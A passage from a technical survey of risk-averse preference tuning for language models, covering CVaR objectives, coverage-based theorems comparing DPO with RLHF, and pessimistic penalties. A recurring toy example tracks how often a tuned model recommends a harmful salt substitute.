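$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{0.1} + 0.999 \log\frac{0.999}{0.9} \approx 0.10.$$

The token that rose a hundredfold has a weight of only 0.001, and its log ratio is negative, so it slightly reduces the total. The penalty comes from the small decrease in the other tokens' probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, the change shifts the argument of $\sigma$ by 0.01. The policy could offset this by favouring the preferred response over the dispreferred one by an extra 10%. An average under the policy would give the raised token a hundred times as much weight.

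CVaR doesn't change this much. No average over a tail can exceed the largest value, and the largest log ratio in the example is $\log(0.999/0.9)$, or about 0.104. The result also depends on which tail is averaged, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its formula for CVaR averages the upper tail, while its general conditions on risk measures fit the lower tail. A step in the derivation moves a minus sign through $\Phi$, which is valid for a mean but swaps the two tails of a CVaR. If $\Phi$ averaged the lowest 1%, the hundredfold increase would change $D$ from 0 to about −0.37, which would count as an improvement in training.

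The reported drift measurements have the same limitation as the risk-averse term because they are computed along the preferred and dispreferred responses in the data. Once a model generates a token that departs from those responses, it could drift a long way without changing the measurements.

### Scoring the policy's own samples

If the policy writes a whole response during training, a reward model can score all of it, including the part after the first departure. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build a risk-averse version of RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. At each step, the current policy completes a batch of prompts, a fixed reward model scores the completions, and the algorithm updates the policy on those with the lowest scores. The algorithm starts with the full batch and gradually narrows to a chosen fraction $\alpha$, because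 a policy trained only on failures from the start would have few successes to learn from.

In one task, GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. For the most negative openings, its continuations had an average sentiment score of −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The last two figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the gap between them is only suggestive. The risk-averse model was slightly worse at predicting coherent text. A single run with the larger GPT-J gave a smaller gain, from −1.51 to −1.11.

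These results are about difficult prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst completions across a batch of prompts and report the average score on the prompts that were most negative to begin with. A model could do well on this measure and still give a terrible answer to one in a thousand requests about salt, because the measure doesn't isolate rare responses to an ordinary prompt.

Liu and colleagues compute the tail separately for each prompt. They train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an extra input, so a user can choose how cautious the model is when running it. A small network turns $\alpha$ into weights for five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. A second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for each prompt and risk level. The algorithm samples 32 responses per prompt and multiplies any shortfall below the threshold by $1/\alpha$.

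On a safety task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average learned safety score on the worst 20% of 64 sampled responses per prompt rose from −2.70 to 8.68. Separate models trained only for that risk level reached 8.63. The risk level chosen for training also affected the score. With the much smaller Pythia-70M, the older risk-averse method scored 8.48 on the worst 20% when trained for $\alpha = 0.1$, but only 5.57 when trained for $\alpha = 0.9$.

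However, the smallest risk level in training was 0.1, and the worst tenth of outcomes is far too broad to isolate the bromide answer. Of policies A and B in the first section, only B ever recommends bromide, but both have a CVaR of exactly 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Risk aversion also changes how much a sampled response counts, but not how often the policy samples it. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a sampled bromide answer can count ten times as much as in ordinary RLHF. If its probability is 0.1%, it turns up in about 3% of sets of 32 responses. It might never turn up, because during training Liu and colleagues sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability at each step. If a response begins with a rarer token, training never samples it, but a model deployed without this cut-off could still produce it.

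### Where the KL penalty goes

There is a more basic problem with the objective as Liu and colleagues write it. They take the CVaR of a reward that already includes the KL penalty:

$$G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The mean of $G$ is the ordinary RLHF objective, and its maximum is $\beta \log Z(x)$. A CVaR of rewards can never exceed the mean, so it cannot exceed this value either. But at the ordinary optimum, $\pi^*$, every response has the same $G$. Substituting the exact solution gives

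$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} = \beta \log Z(x).$$

A constant has the same average over its worst 1% of outcomes as over all of them, so $\pi^*$ also maximizes the CVaR at every risk level. If the policy's form is unrestricted, exact training would give the same model whether $\alpha$ was 0.001 or 1.

In the first section's example, with rewards of 1, 0 and −5, the optimal policy recommends bromide about 3 times in a million. The bromide answer's $G$ is −5 plus a credit of 5.71 for being much rarer than in the reference model, or 0.71, which is also the herb answer's $G$. The differences between risk levels in the experiments must therefore come from models that fall short of this optimum, or from approximations in the algorithms. This is plausible because the adjustments are small and training is finite.

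Taking the KL penalty outside the CVaR, so that only the reward enters the tail, would restore the effect of $\alpha$ at the optimum. For a given threshold $\eta$, the best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{\max(\eta - r(x,y),\, 0)}{\alpha\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model gives bromide a probability of 0.1% and splits the rest evenly between herbs and the curt answer. With $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and rewards of 2.2 for herbs and 0 for the curt answer, the best threshold is 2.2. If bromide correctly receives a reward of −5, this objective reduces its probability relative to herbs by a factor of $e^{72}$, compared with $e^{7.2}$ in ordinary RLHF.

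The change also helps when the reward model is moderately wrong. A score above the threshold adds no extra reward, so if bromide scores 5, the rate at which the policy recommends it rises only to 0.2%, compared with 2.9% in ordinary RLHF. But if bromide scores 10.7, the best threshold jumps to 10.7, and the policy recommends bromide almost every time.

### When the rewards are unknown

We can ask what CVaR guarantees if the scores of unseen responses aren't trusted at all. Suppose a policy gives total probability $m$ to responses whose rewards are unknown, except that none is below $r_{\min}$. In the worst case, they all have that reward and fill the tail first:

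$$\text{worst-case CVaR}_\alpha = \begin{cases} r_{\min} & \text{if } m \ge \alpha, \\[4pt] \dfrac{m}{\alpha}\, r_{\min} + \left(1 - \dfrac{m}{\alpha}\right) K & \text{if } m < \alpha. \end{cases}$$

Here $K$ is the average reward of the known responses that fill the rest of the tail. Suppose the minimum reward is −100 and every known response has a reward of 0. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the worst cases are as follows.

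| Probability of responses with unknown reward | Worst-case mean | Worst-case CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.01 | −1 |
| 0.1% | −0.1 | −10 |
| 0.5% | −0.5 | −50 |
| 1% | −1 | −100 |
| 5% | −5 | −100 |

Let $m$ be the probability that the policy gives a response whose reward is unknown. An $m$ of 0.1% barely changes the mean but lowers the worst-case CVaR by 10 points. To keep the worst-case CVaR above −1, $m$ must be no more than 1 in 10,000. Once $m$ reaches $\alpha$, the known responses no longer affect the worst-case CVaR, however good they are. If the reward has no lower bound, neither does the CVaR, unless $m$ is zero.

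A smaller $\alpha$ therefore makes the objective more cautious about known harms but harder to guarantee. It multiplies the effect of unknown responses by $1/\alpha$ until they fill the whole tail.

The same factor appears in statistical work on contextual bandits, where an algorithm sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. A prompt and a response fit this description. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the risk of a new policy from records of an old one. They first estimate the new policy's cumulative reward distribution, $F(t)$, the probability of a reward of at most $t$. To do so, they weight each recorded reward by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action. They then calculate CVaR from the estimate. If rewards lie in a range of width $D$, then

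$$|\text{error in CVaR}_\alpha| \le \frac{D}{\alpha}\, \max_t |\text{error in } F(t)|.$$

Unknown rewards with total probability $m$ can change $F$ by at most $m$. With $D = 100$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $m = 0.001$, the error is at most 10, which matches the table.

Huang and colleagues prove that the error in $F$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records. But they assume that the new policy never takes an action that the old one could not have taken. For a language model, this would mean that the data source could have produced every response the policy gives. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, drop this assumption. Each policy they consider takes one fixed action in each context. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, their estimate satisfies

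$$\max_t |\text{error in } F(t)| \le (\sigma_\pi + 1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\log\frac{8}{\delta}} + r_\pi.$$

The number $\sigma_\pi$ grows when the old policy rarely took the actions that the new one takes. The last term, $r_\pi$, is the share of recorded contexts in which the old policy could never have taken the new policy's action. More data reduces the first term but not $r_\pi$. If, on 0.1% of prompts, the new policy gives an answer the old policy could never have given, the CVaR at the 1% level remains uncertain by up to 10 points, even with unlimited data.

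The method fills this gap by assuming the lowest possible reward for every action outside the support. It then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and picks the policy with the best result. Wan and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's risk is close to that of the best available policy if the data cover that best policy well. They also consider filling the gap with a model's predictions, in which case the model's error on the unsupported actions replaces $r_\pi$. A reward model that scores unseen responses has a similar role, and the bound is only as good as the reward model's accuracy on those responses, which can't be checked against the data.

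This formula is harder to apply to responses that the source could have produced but didn't. Suppose that for 0.1% of prompts, the source had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving the policy's response. Then $r_\pi$ is zero, but $\sigma_\pi$ is at least 31,000. With 100,000 records and 95% confidence, the bound on the error in $F$ exceeds 600, even though $F$ is a probability and can't be wrong by more than 1. It would be better to treat such responses as impossible for the source, which limits their effect on $F$ to about 0.001.

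Both bandit papers also assume observed numerical rewards within known limits, and Wan and colleagues assume known probabilities for the old policy's actions. Preference pairs contain no numerical rewards, and comparisons alone don't limit how bad an unseen response could be. Developers who reuse public datasets may also not know how likely the source was to write each response. To apply these guarantees, developers would have to get the missing information elsewhere.

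### Risk from missing knowledge

CVaR usually measures risk from chance, where the possible rewards are known but the policy's output varies. It can also cover uncertainty about the rewards themselves. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses it for both in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns to act from a fixed record of past actions. Earlier risk-averse methods in that field used a risk measure only for chance. They handled uncertainty about rewards by keeping the policy close to the data or lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

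Rigter and colleagues instead train several models of the environment on the same data and pool their predictions. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are missing. Disagreement widens the spread of the pooled prediction and so lowers its CVaR. In the simplest case, with normal distributions, the variance of the pooled outcome is proportional to $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2$, where $\sigma_A$ measures chance and $\sigma_E$ measures disagreement. The CVaR of a normal distribution at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 1.75 standard deviations below its mean. If $\sigma_A = 1$ and the scale factor is 1, raising $\sigma_E$ from 0 to 5 increases this gap from about 1.8 to 8.9.

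A one-step problem in which each action is a number illustrates the effect. Maximizing the average predicted reward selects the action 1, which lies outside the data. Among actions in the data, 0.4 has the highest average reward, but its outcomes vary widely. Maximizing CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ selects −0.35, which is in the data and has predictable outcomes.

A similar approach to preference tuning would train several reward models on the same pairs. Suppose nine out of ten give the bromide answer a score of 2 and one gives it −90. The average is −7.2, but the average over the worst tenth of the models is −90. This calculation applies to a single response, so the low score counts in full no matter how rarely the policy gives that response. If the risk measure instead covered all of the policy's outputs, a score of −90 would have a probability of only 0.01% at a bromide rate of 0.1%.

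The method depends on disagreement between the reward models. Models trained on the same pairs, perhaps starting from the same language model, may all learn to score confident, specific advice above a curt reply. If all ten score bromide at about 2, the risk-averse term has no disagreement to penalize and can't distinguish their agreement from agreement based on evidence.

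## Theorems comparing offline and online training

Song and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF can come close to the best policy under weaker conditions on data coverage than offline DPO needs, even though its reward model may misjudge unseen responses. They score a policy by $J(\pi)$, the KL-regularized objective from the first section with the true reward $r^*$, averaged over prompts. They assume that the reference model generated the pairs, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that $r^*$ is bounded.

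### An accurate implicit reward with an infinite penalty

Their Proposition 4.1 starts by granting DPO more than preference pairs can teach. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt, but the proposition assumes that DPO has this constant almost right too. Let $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z^*(x)$ be the policy's implicit reward, where $Z^*$ is the constant that belongs to the optimal policy. The assumption is that

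$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Even so, if the reference model never produces some response, there is a policy that satisfies this condition and has $J(\pi) = -\infty$.

The proof needs only three responses. The reference model can produce $y_1$ and $y_2$ but not $y_3$, so the optimal policy $\pi^*$ also gives $y_3$ a probability of zero. Now take a policy whose implicit reward is too low by exactly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Its mean squared error is $\varepsilon$, as allowed. Solving for the probabilities gives

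$$\pi(y_1) = e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_1), \qquad \pi(y_2) = e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_2).$$

The optimal probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ sum to one, so these two sum to $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$. The rest must go to $y_3$:

$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta} > 0.$$

The reverse KL is then infinite, because it contains the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero. This example works even when labellers disagree, unlike the three-response example of Xu and colleagues.

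The proof is the scaling argument again, with $c = e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$ and the reward error $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $y_3$ gets 9.5% of the probability. With an error of 0.001 it gets only 0.1%, but the KL penalty is still infinite. We therefore can't infer from an infinite KL divergence how often the policy gives the uncovered response. In this example, $y_3$ becomes rarer as $\varepsilon$ shrinks because the assumption fixes the absolute level of the reward, which comparisons can't determine.

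Proposition 4.2, the result for IPO, doesn't determine the outputs' absolute probabilities. If the loss makes $y_1$ five times as likely as $y_2$, then the distributions (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) over $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ both minimize it, and more data from the same source won't rule out either one.

### How coverage multiplies the error

DPO does have a guarantee if coverage is good enough. Theorem 4.1 assumes global coverage with a constant of $C_{\text{glo}}$. Then

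$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The proof uses the fact that a DPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. It can therefore fall short on the true reward only where the two rewards differ:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big].$$

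The first term measures how much the implicit reward underrates the best policy's responses, and the second measures how much it overrates the trained policy's responses. But $\varepsilon$ measures errors on the reference model's responses. Moving from the reference model's distribution to either policy's can multiply the error by up to the largest probability ratio between them, which is why $C_{\text{glo}}$ appears in the bound.

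If the reference model recommends bromide once in a thousand answers, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least 1,000. The theorem then guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only if the typical reward error is below 0.0001. The mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so the number of pairs needed grows with the square of $C_{\text{glo}}$. For 100-token responses, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

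Agarwal and colleagues prove a related bound for a broad family of offline losses. The bound depends on coverage and on the curvature of the loss, which determines how tightly a small excess loss limits the remaining error. IPO's squared loss has better curvature than DPO's logistic loss, which flattens out when the gap within a pair is large. Agarwal and colleagues also assume limits on the policy's log-ratio gaps, but only for pairs that the data source can produce. If the source would never produce an answer recommending bromide, the assumption doesn't limit the policy's log-ratio for that answer.

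### What a bounded reward model adds

For two-stage RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores all lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. Lemma 4.1 then limits how far the exact RLHF policy can move from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Training could have kept the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. The policy it chooses must do at least as well on average score minus the penalty, so its penalty can't exceed its gain in average score, which is at most $2R'$.

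Theorem 4.2 uses this limit to replace global coverage with local coverage. Only policies within a KL distance of $2R'/\beta$ matter now, and $C_{\text{loc}}$ is the largest probability ratio among them. If the reward model has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

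Local coverage is a weaker condition, but taken literally, it isn't much weaker for long responses. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20. At least one 100-token response has a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, and a policy could give it almost 2% probability within that limit. This makes $C_{\text{loc}}$ about $10^{468}$.

The separation is easier to defend with the earlier limit on how much exact RLHF can raise a response's probability, which here is a factor of $e^{2R'/\beta}$, or about 500 million. If the true rewards lie in the same range, the limit also applies to the optimal policy, and the proof works with $e^{2R'/\beta}$ in place of $C_{\text{loc}}$. The factor is still very large, but it doesn't grow with the length of the response.

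RLHF's guarantee depends on the reward model being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same three-response example if the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalize scores. DPO's implicit reward, however, is a log ratio that grows without bound as the reference probability approaches zero. Capping the reverse KL would give DPO the same kind of guarantee, and the paper's hybrid method, HyPO, approximates such a cap with unlabelled samples from the policy.

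### Without exact zeros

The infinite penalty, like the zeros in Xu and colleagues' example, can't occur in an ordinary language model, but the underlying problem can. In an appendix, Song and colleagues describe a response with a reference probability of $1/n^4$ whose implicit reward is too high by $n$. This error adds only $n^2/n^4 = 1/n^2$ to the mean squared error. As $n$ grows, the measured error approaches zero while the policy moves arbitrarily far from the reference model. In this example each policy has its own normalizing constant, so the small error no longer keeps the covered responses near their optimal probabilities.

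In the salt example, suppose the reference model recommends herbs 60% of the time, recommends bromide once in 160,000 answers, and otherwise gives the curt answer. The true rewards are 1 for herbs, 0 for the curt answer and −5 for bromide, with $\beta = 1$. The implicit reward is right about the first two but gives bromide 15 instead of −5. Its mean squared error is only 0.0025, yet the policy recommends bromide 91% of the time. If a reward model made the same mistake but developers clipped its scores to between −5 and 5, the rate would be about 0.05%. So a bounded reward still has an advantage without exact zeros, but the advantage is a matter of degree.

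These counterexamples treat the reward of each response as a separate unknown. If responses share features, comparisons between some of them can determine the reward of another. Song and colleagues give an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the features of $y_2$ lie halfway between those of $y_1$ and $y_3$. If comparisons show that $y_2$ is 4.5 points worse than $y_1$, then $y_3$ must be 9 points worse than $y_1$, even though no comparison includes $y_3$. Training on $y_1$ and $y_2$ would correctly make $y_3$ rarer.

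### How on-policy data improve

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, assume this kind of structure. Every policy they consider has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ features, and training adjusts only their weights, $\theta$. The weights have a total length of at most $B$.

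Comparing two responses gives information about a feature's weight only if the responses differ in that feature. Coverage in this setting is therefore defined by how much features vary. A sampling policy has a coverage constant of $C$ if, in every direction of feature space, the target policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampling policy's. The theorems use the largest constant among policies within a given distance of the target.

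Theorem 2.2 applies to any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the initial policy. For some target policy, such a method needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to learn the weights to within an error of $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the target spreads its probability almost evenly over many responses, but the initial policy nearly always gives the same one. Most pairs then contain two copies of that response and provide no information, and $C$ is about $e^B$.

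On-policy DPO starts with the same uninformative data, but each update improves the next batch. If $r_k$ is a limit on the error after round $k$ and $n$ is the batch size, their analysis gives

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\, C(r_k),$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage constant at distance $r$ from the target, and $A$ collects the other factors. A smaller error means better coverage, which in turn reduces the next error.

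To see how fast this can go, suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, an upper limit in their setting, and the error starts at 5. The batch is just large enough to reduce the error limit to 2 in the first round.

| Batches used | Error limit, new batch from each updated policy | Error limit, all batches from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.0 |

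By this formula, reaching an error of 0.014 would take about 21,000 batches from the initial policy. The on-policy error stops falling at about that level because coverage is already nearly perfect, so only a larger batch would reduce it further.

Kim and colleagues summarize the difference as follows, leaving out constants, dimension and some logarithmic factors:

$$n_{\text{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \sim \max\left(C \log\frac{B}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

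On-policy DPO still has the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, but $C$ no longer multiplies it. If $C$ is a million and $B$ is 14, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10 billion pairs offline and 7 million on-policy. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes about a trillion pairs offline and 200 million on-policy.

### Conditions for the faster rate

The first batch must be large enough to produce an improvement. With a tenth of the batch size in the table, the error limit after one round would be 6.3, worse than the starting value. The required size is on the order of $C$, which can be exponential in $B$. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner starting from the same policy needs about that many samples, whether it trains online or offline. On-policy training makes fast progress once its samples contain the informative responses, but may take a long time to produce the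 first ones.

The labels must also be correct. If an AI judge consistently approves of responses that recommend sodium bromide, training converges to the judge's preferences. And some choice of weights must reproduce the optimal policy exactly. If the features don't distinguish sodium bromide from a safe salt substitute, no amount of sampling will teach the model to treat the two differently.

Another condition is that the target policy's own responses vary by at least some amount, $\lambda$, in every direction of feature space. The required number of samples grows with $1/\lambda$. This is a particular problem for rare harms, because a policy that is better at avoiding a harm generates samples with less information about it. In the first section's example, the optimal policy recommends bromide about 3 times in a million. If each response has its own feature, $\lambda$ is then at most about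 5 in a million, which multiplies the required batch size by at least 200,000.

### Designing the data in advance

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the dependence on both $C$ and $\lambda$. It uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements that make predictions as precise as possible. Their sampler picks prompts and responses that keep the largest prediction error small. For a single prompt with three unrelated responses, it would sample each response a third of the time, however rarely the reference model gives it.

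Training takes two rounds, each with half its samples from the current policy and half from the fixed design. The design samples in the first batch provide enough information about every direction to give the updated policy good coverage, and the second batch refines the estimate. If the true rewards are bounded, the method needs on the order of $dB^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs.

The final theorem measures error mainly in the directions where the target policy's responses vary, so a mistake about bromide would add little to the measured error. A step in the proof is more useful for rare harms because it bounds the error in any response's score. Under the design, that error, relative to the design's average response to the same prompt, is at most $d$ times the typical error on data from the design, where $d$ is the number of features. For a thousand features, the multiplier is 1,000, compared with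 $10^{470}$ for global coverage.

This bound applies after the first round, when the "current policy" is still the reference model, so developers could collect that whole batch before training starts. A fixed dataset can therefore limit errors on responses it doesn't contain, if it covers every relevant feature. For harmful responses, this could mean writing and labelling examples that the model would almost never produce.

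Probably no one could build such a design for a real language model. The features must be known in advance, the reward must be a weighted sum of them, and whoever builds the design must consider every possible response to every prompt.

### From average reward to the tail

The theorems so far bound the shortfall in $J$ or the distance to a target policy. The two are closely related because the shortfall equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, as the first section showed. Neither is a bound on CVaR, and there can be a large change in the tail even when the shortfall is small.

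With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy recommends bromide 3.3 times in a million. Raising that rate to 0.18%, while keeping the other responses in the same proportions, creates a shortfall of less than 0.01. But the policy then recommends bromide more than 500 times as often, and the CVaR for the worst 0.1% of answers drops from −0.02 to −5.

In principle, a strong enough average guarantee would also limit rare harmful outputs. Keeping the bromide rate below 10 in a million would require a shortfall below about 0.000004. The bounds by Song and colleagues shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so lowering them from 0.01 to that level would take about 5 million times as much data.

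The main convergence theorem by Kim and colleagues has a more useful consequence. It bounds the distance between the learned weights and the target weights, and the features have a length of at most 1. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then for every response

$$\pi(y \mid x) \le e^{2\varepsilon}\,\pi^*(y \mid x).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no response can be more than 22% more likely under the trained policy than under the target policy. If the target policy is safe, this limits the probability of rare harmful outputs. Offline data that achieve the same accuracy give the same guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if a fixed set of known features determines every reward, including the rewards of unlabelled responses.

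### The cost of learning CVaR

A separate line of work asks how many samples it takes to find a policy with a good CVaR. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses one of $k$ actions and observes a reward between 0 and 1. They prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem on which its average shortfall in CVaR over $n$ rounds is at least on the order of $\sqrt{k/(\alpha n)}$. To get the shortfall down to $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs about

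$$n \sim \frac{k}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) expresses the same lower bound as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$. For average reward, the factor $1/\alpha$ disappears.

The proof compares two actions that look almost the same. One fails with probability $\alpha$ and the other less often, with a reward of 0 for failure and 1 for success. The first action's CVaR is 0. If the second action fails half as often, its CVaR is 0.5, because half of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its outcomes are successes. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$, a thousand trials would produce about one failure from the first action and either one or none from the second, which isn't enough to distinguish them. Telling them apart takes several thousand trials, or several million if $\alpha$ is one in a million.

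Only a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples fall in the tail, so $n$ samples contain about $\alpha n$ useful ones. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) gives the same intuition for the extra factor. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that matches their lower bound for this problem up to logarithmic factors, so the dependence on $1/\alpha$ can't be much worse than in that bound.

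The lower bound holds for learners that choose every action and receive its true reward, so on-policy sampling can't remove the factor $1/\alpha$, although it can reduce the effect of poor coverage. The same factor applies to offline learners, which may also have poor coverage.

Applying CVaR at every step of a sequence can require far more trials. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that some problems with $T$ steps require on the order of $k/(\alpha^{T-1}\varepsilon^2)$ trials. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $T = 10$, the objective can depend on a state that the learner reaches only once in a billion attempts. The bound concerns environments with unknown random transitions, so it matters more for models that act over many steps in an unpredictable environment than for models that write a single response, where each token is just added to the text.

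*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner can optimize CVaR from comparisons alone, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the algorithm chooses two policies and receives a comparison of their outputs. Its average shortfall in CVaR approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The result relies on choosing what to compare, so it doesn't carry over to a fixed set of pairs.

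Comparisons within prompts are also insufficient when the tail spans many prompts, because they leave an unknown constant in the reward for each prompt. The constant shifts every policy's CVaR on that prompt equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best there, but the constants do determine which answers belong to the worst fraction across prompts. For example, a poisonous recommendation and a badly formatted poem may both lose their comparisons, but those comparisons don't show which is worse.

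As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR becomes the worst outcome that has positive probability. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove that no finite number of samples is enough to learn this value in general. They compare an action that always succeeds with one that fails very rarely. If the failure rate is one in a billion, a million trials will all succeed 99.9% of the time, and any larger number of trials would still probably miss a failure that is rare enough. For a softmax language model, this value is uninformative anyway, because every response has positive probability. A useful tail guarantee therefore has to specify how rare a harm must be.

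## Pessimism about unseen responses

An algorithm that can't collect new labels can't check whether the bromide answer deserves its score, but it can avoid relying on that score. A pessimistic algorithm evaluates each policy under the least favourable reward consistent with the data, then chooses the policy with the best result. A policy that often recommends bromide does badly whatever the reward model predicts, while one that mostly recommends herbs does well because the data cover herbs thoroughly.

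No one can list every reward function that fits a dataset, so practical methods subtract a penalty that is supposed to grow with uncertainty. The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO looks like one, but Huang and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak for this purpose.

### The price of making a rare response common

Suppose the reference model recommends bromide once in a million answers. Training raises that rate and lowers the probabilities of all other responses in proportion. The table compares three ways of measuring the change. Reverse KL is the usual penalty. Forward KL swaps the two models, averaging the log ratio of reference to policy probability over the reference model's samples. The last column is the average probability ratio, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$.

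| Bromide rate after training | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Average probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.006 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 101 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 | 10,001 |
| 100% | infinite | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

At a rate of 1%, bromide is 10,000 times as common as before. This barely affects forward KL, which weights bromide by its old probability. Reverse KL uses the new probability but multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio, 9.2, so bromide adds only about 0.09. The average ratio uses the full 10,000, so bromide adds 100.

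A limit on reverse KL therefore allows large changes in rare events. Take any set of responses $E$, and let the policy give only responses from $E$, in the same proportions as the reference model. Every ratio is then $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(E)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(E)}.$$

Under a KL limit of $K$ nats (KL measured with natural logarithms), an event with reference probability $e^{-K}$ can become certain. A one-in-a-million event can become certain under a limit of 13.8 nats, and its probability can reach about 9.5% under a limit of 1 nat. Limiting the average ratio to 10 would keep that probability below about 0.3%.

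### Turning reward error into a penalty

The average ratio is more than a stricter penalty. It also measures how far an error in the reward model can spread. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses, and write $C_\pi$ for the average ratio of policy $\pi$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|\text{error}(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|\text{error}(y)|\right] \le \sqrt{C_\pi}\;\varepsilon.$$

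Suppose a reward model scores bromide at 10, the same as herbs, when its true reward is −90. If the model scores every other response correctly and bromide's reference probability is one in a million, then $\varepsilon$ is only 0.1. A policy that recommends bromide 1% of the time has an average error of 1, and the formula gives $\sqrt{101} \times 0.1$, or 1.005. The reverse KL is only 0.08, which does not indicate an error this large.

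A pessimistic algorithm can subtract this possible error from the predicted reward. The square root is awkward to optimize, but for any $\beta > 0$,

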